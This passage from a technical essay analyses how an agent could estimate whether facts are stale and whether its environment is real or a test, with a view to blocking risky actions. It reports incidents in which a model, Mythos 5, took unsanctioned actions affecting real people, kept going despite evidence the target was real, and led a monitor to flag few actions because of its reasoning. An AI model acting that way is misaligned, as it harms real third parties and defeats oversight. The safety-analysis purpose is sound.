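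$$q(t+\Delta) = q^\infty + \left(q(t)-q^\infty\right)e^{-(\lambda+\mu)\Delta}, \qquad q^\infty = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the fact becomes false and $\mu$ the rate at which it becomes true again. This is the Markov switching of the interacting multiple model filter with two candidates, "still true" and "no longer true". If both rates are 0.001 per step, a fact that was certain 500 steps ago now has a 32% chance of being false.

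In tests without any checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on facts that were still true, but on only 6.3% of those that relied on facts that had changed. *ERRAND* observes the results of ordinary actions, which don't count toward its limit on checks, and makes an extra check only if the answer is likely to affect a decision. Its success rate was 10 points higher than that of a system that had the same limit but rechecked facts eagerly.

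A single fact is either true or false, so the bank needs no catch-all model for it. But the bank can't detect changes in anything not on its list of facts. In Anthropic's tests, the list could have included "This network has no internet access." A successful outside connection would have shown that statement to be false if separate software, instead of the agent, had judged the result.

Stored procedures need similar monitoring. *Many Steps into One* (2026) measures how long different alarms take to detect that a stored procedure has become unreliable, while allowing one false alarm per 10,000 uses of a working procedure. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise in a procedure's failure rate from 5% to 30% adds $\ln 6$, or 1.79, to its score for each failure and subtracts 0.31 for each success, so about six successes cancel one failure.

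### Calibrated probabilities for text

Each candidate also has to assign a probability to what the agent observes. Language models already compute probabilities for text, so an engineer could give one model two descriptions of the environment, "simulated" and "real", and compare the probabilities it assigns to a tool's output under each. But small errors accumulate over long texts. If the "simulated" description makes each token only 1% likelier for some irrelevant reason, such as style, the likelihood ratio for an output of 1,000 tokens will be about 21,000 to 1 in favour of "simulated".

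The engineer would therefore have to calibrate the scores on outputs known to be real and outputs known to be simulated. Anthropic's fresh copies judged 79% of the outputs in the Mythos 5 incident to be real, but the assessment gives no matching figure for simulated outputs. If the copies also called 26% of simulated outputs real, each judgement of "real" would favour that conclusion by 3 to 1, but if they called 79% of them real, the judgement would provide no evidence.

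Existing tests of "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, provide some of this data. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and found AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. These figures measure how well the models rank transcripts, not whether their probabilities are accurate. In one experiment, the identity of the language model that wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variance in scores, so a bank that used such scores would partly be detecting writing style.

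A test can take place on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. An agent that correctly recognized these runs as tests could still have been wrong to think them harmless. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a more relevant comparison, in which a model sees two transcripts that begin with the same request and must pick the one with a real environment.

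Better simulations will make it harder to tell whether an agent is in a simulation or in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared three measures of evaluation awareness in simulated and real use of GPT-5.2. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones, so a single sign of evaluation awareness is weak evidence about which setting the agent is in.

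### Evidence that depends on other evidence

The 71% figure assumes five independent observations. If all five were web pages loaded through the same connection, a simulation that could produce one could probably produce the others. In the extreme case, they count as one observation, and the probability of "real" rises only to 2.9%. A Kalman filter handles dependence by predicting each observation from the earlier ones. A text-based bank would have to do the same, for example by estimating how probable the fifth page is under each candidate, given the first four.

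*ERRAND* treats facts as independent when it combines them. If a procedure relies on three facts, each with a 32% chance of being false, it calculates a 68% chance that the procedure is out of date. If one software update would change all three together, the correct figure is 32%. Wu and colleagues ran a separate test with correlated changes because of this assumption. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 400 scenarios with outdated memories and found that the models also struggled to recognize when one change in a user's situation invalidated related memories.

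### Readings that do not rely on the agent's account

A bank that took its evidence from the agent's own reasoning would inherit the agent's bias. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the reasoning can also help, as in the incident with the internal research model, where the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

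Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in Mythos 5's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into text. The tool's text described the environment as real for 19% of the actions whose written reasoning described it as simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence, because the tool can produce false explanations.

The log of tool calls is a simpler source. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) analysed 7,040 tasks by 20 models and found that the average number of tool-use rounds rose from 10.7 to 12.7 on the first task affected by a change. Three tasks later it had fallen to 11.2. A monitor could track this number without interpreting any text, but a difficult task might also raise it, and GPT-5.4 didn't show the increase.

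An accurate probability doesn't help if the agent ignores it. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, then reran the model from there. When the evidence of a real environment was stronger, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated alternative.

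The bank's output should therefore go to software that can block an action. The probability of "real" needed to block an action depends on the possible harm. If harming a real system is 50 times as bad as completing the step in a simulation is good, the agent should stop once the probability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. In the example with five observations, the first observation raises the probability above that threshold.
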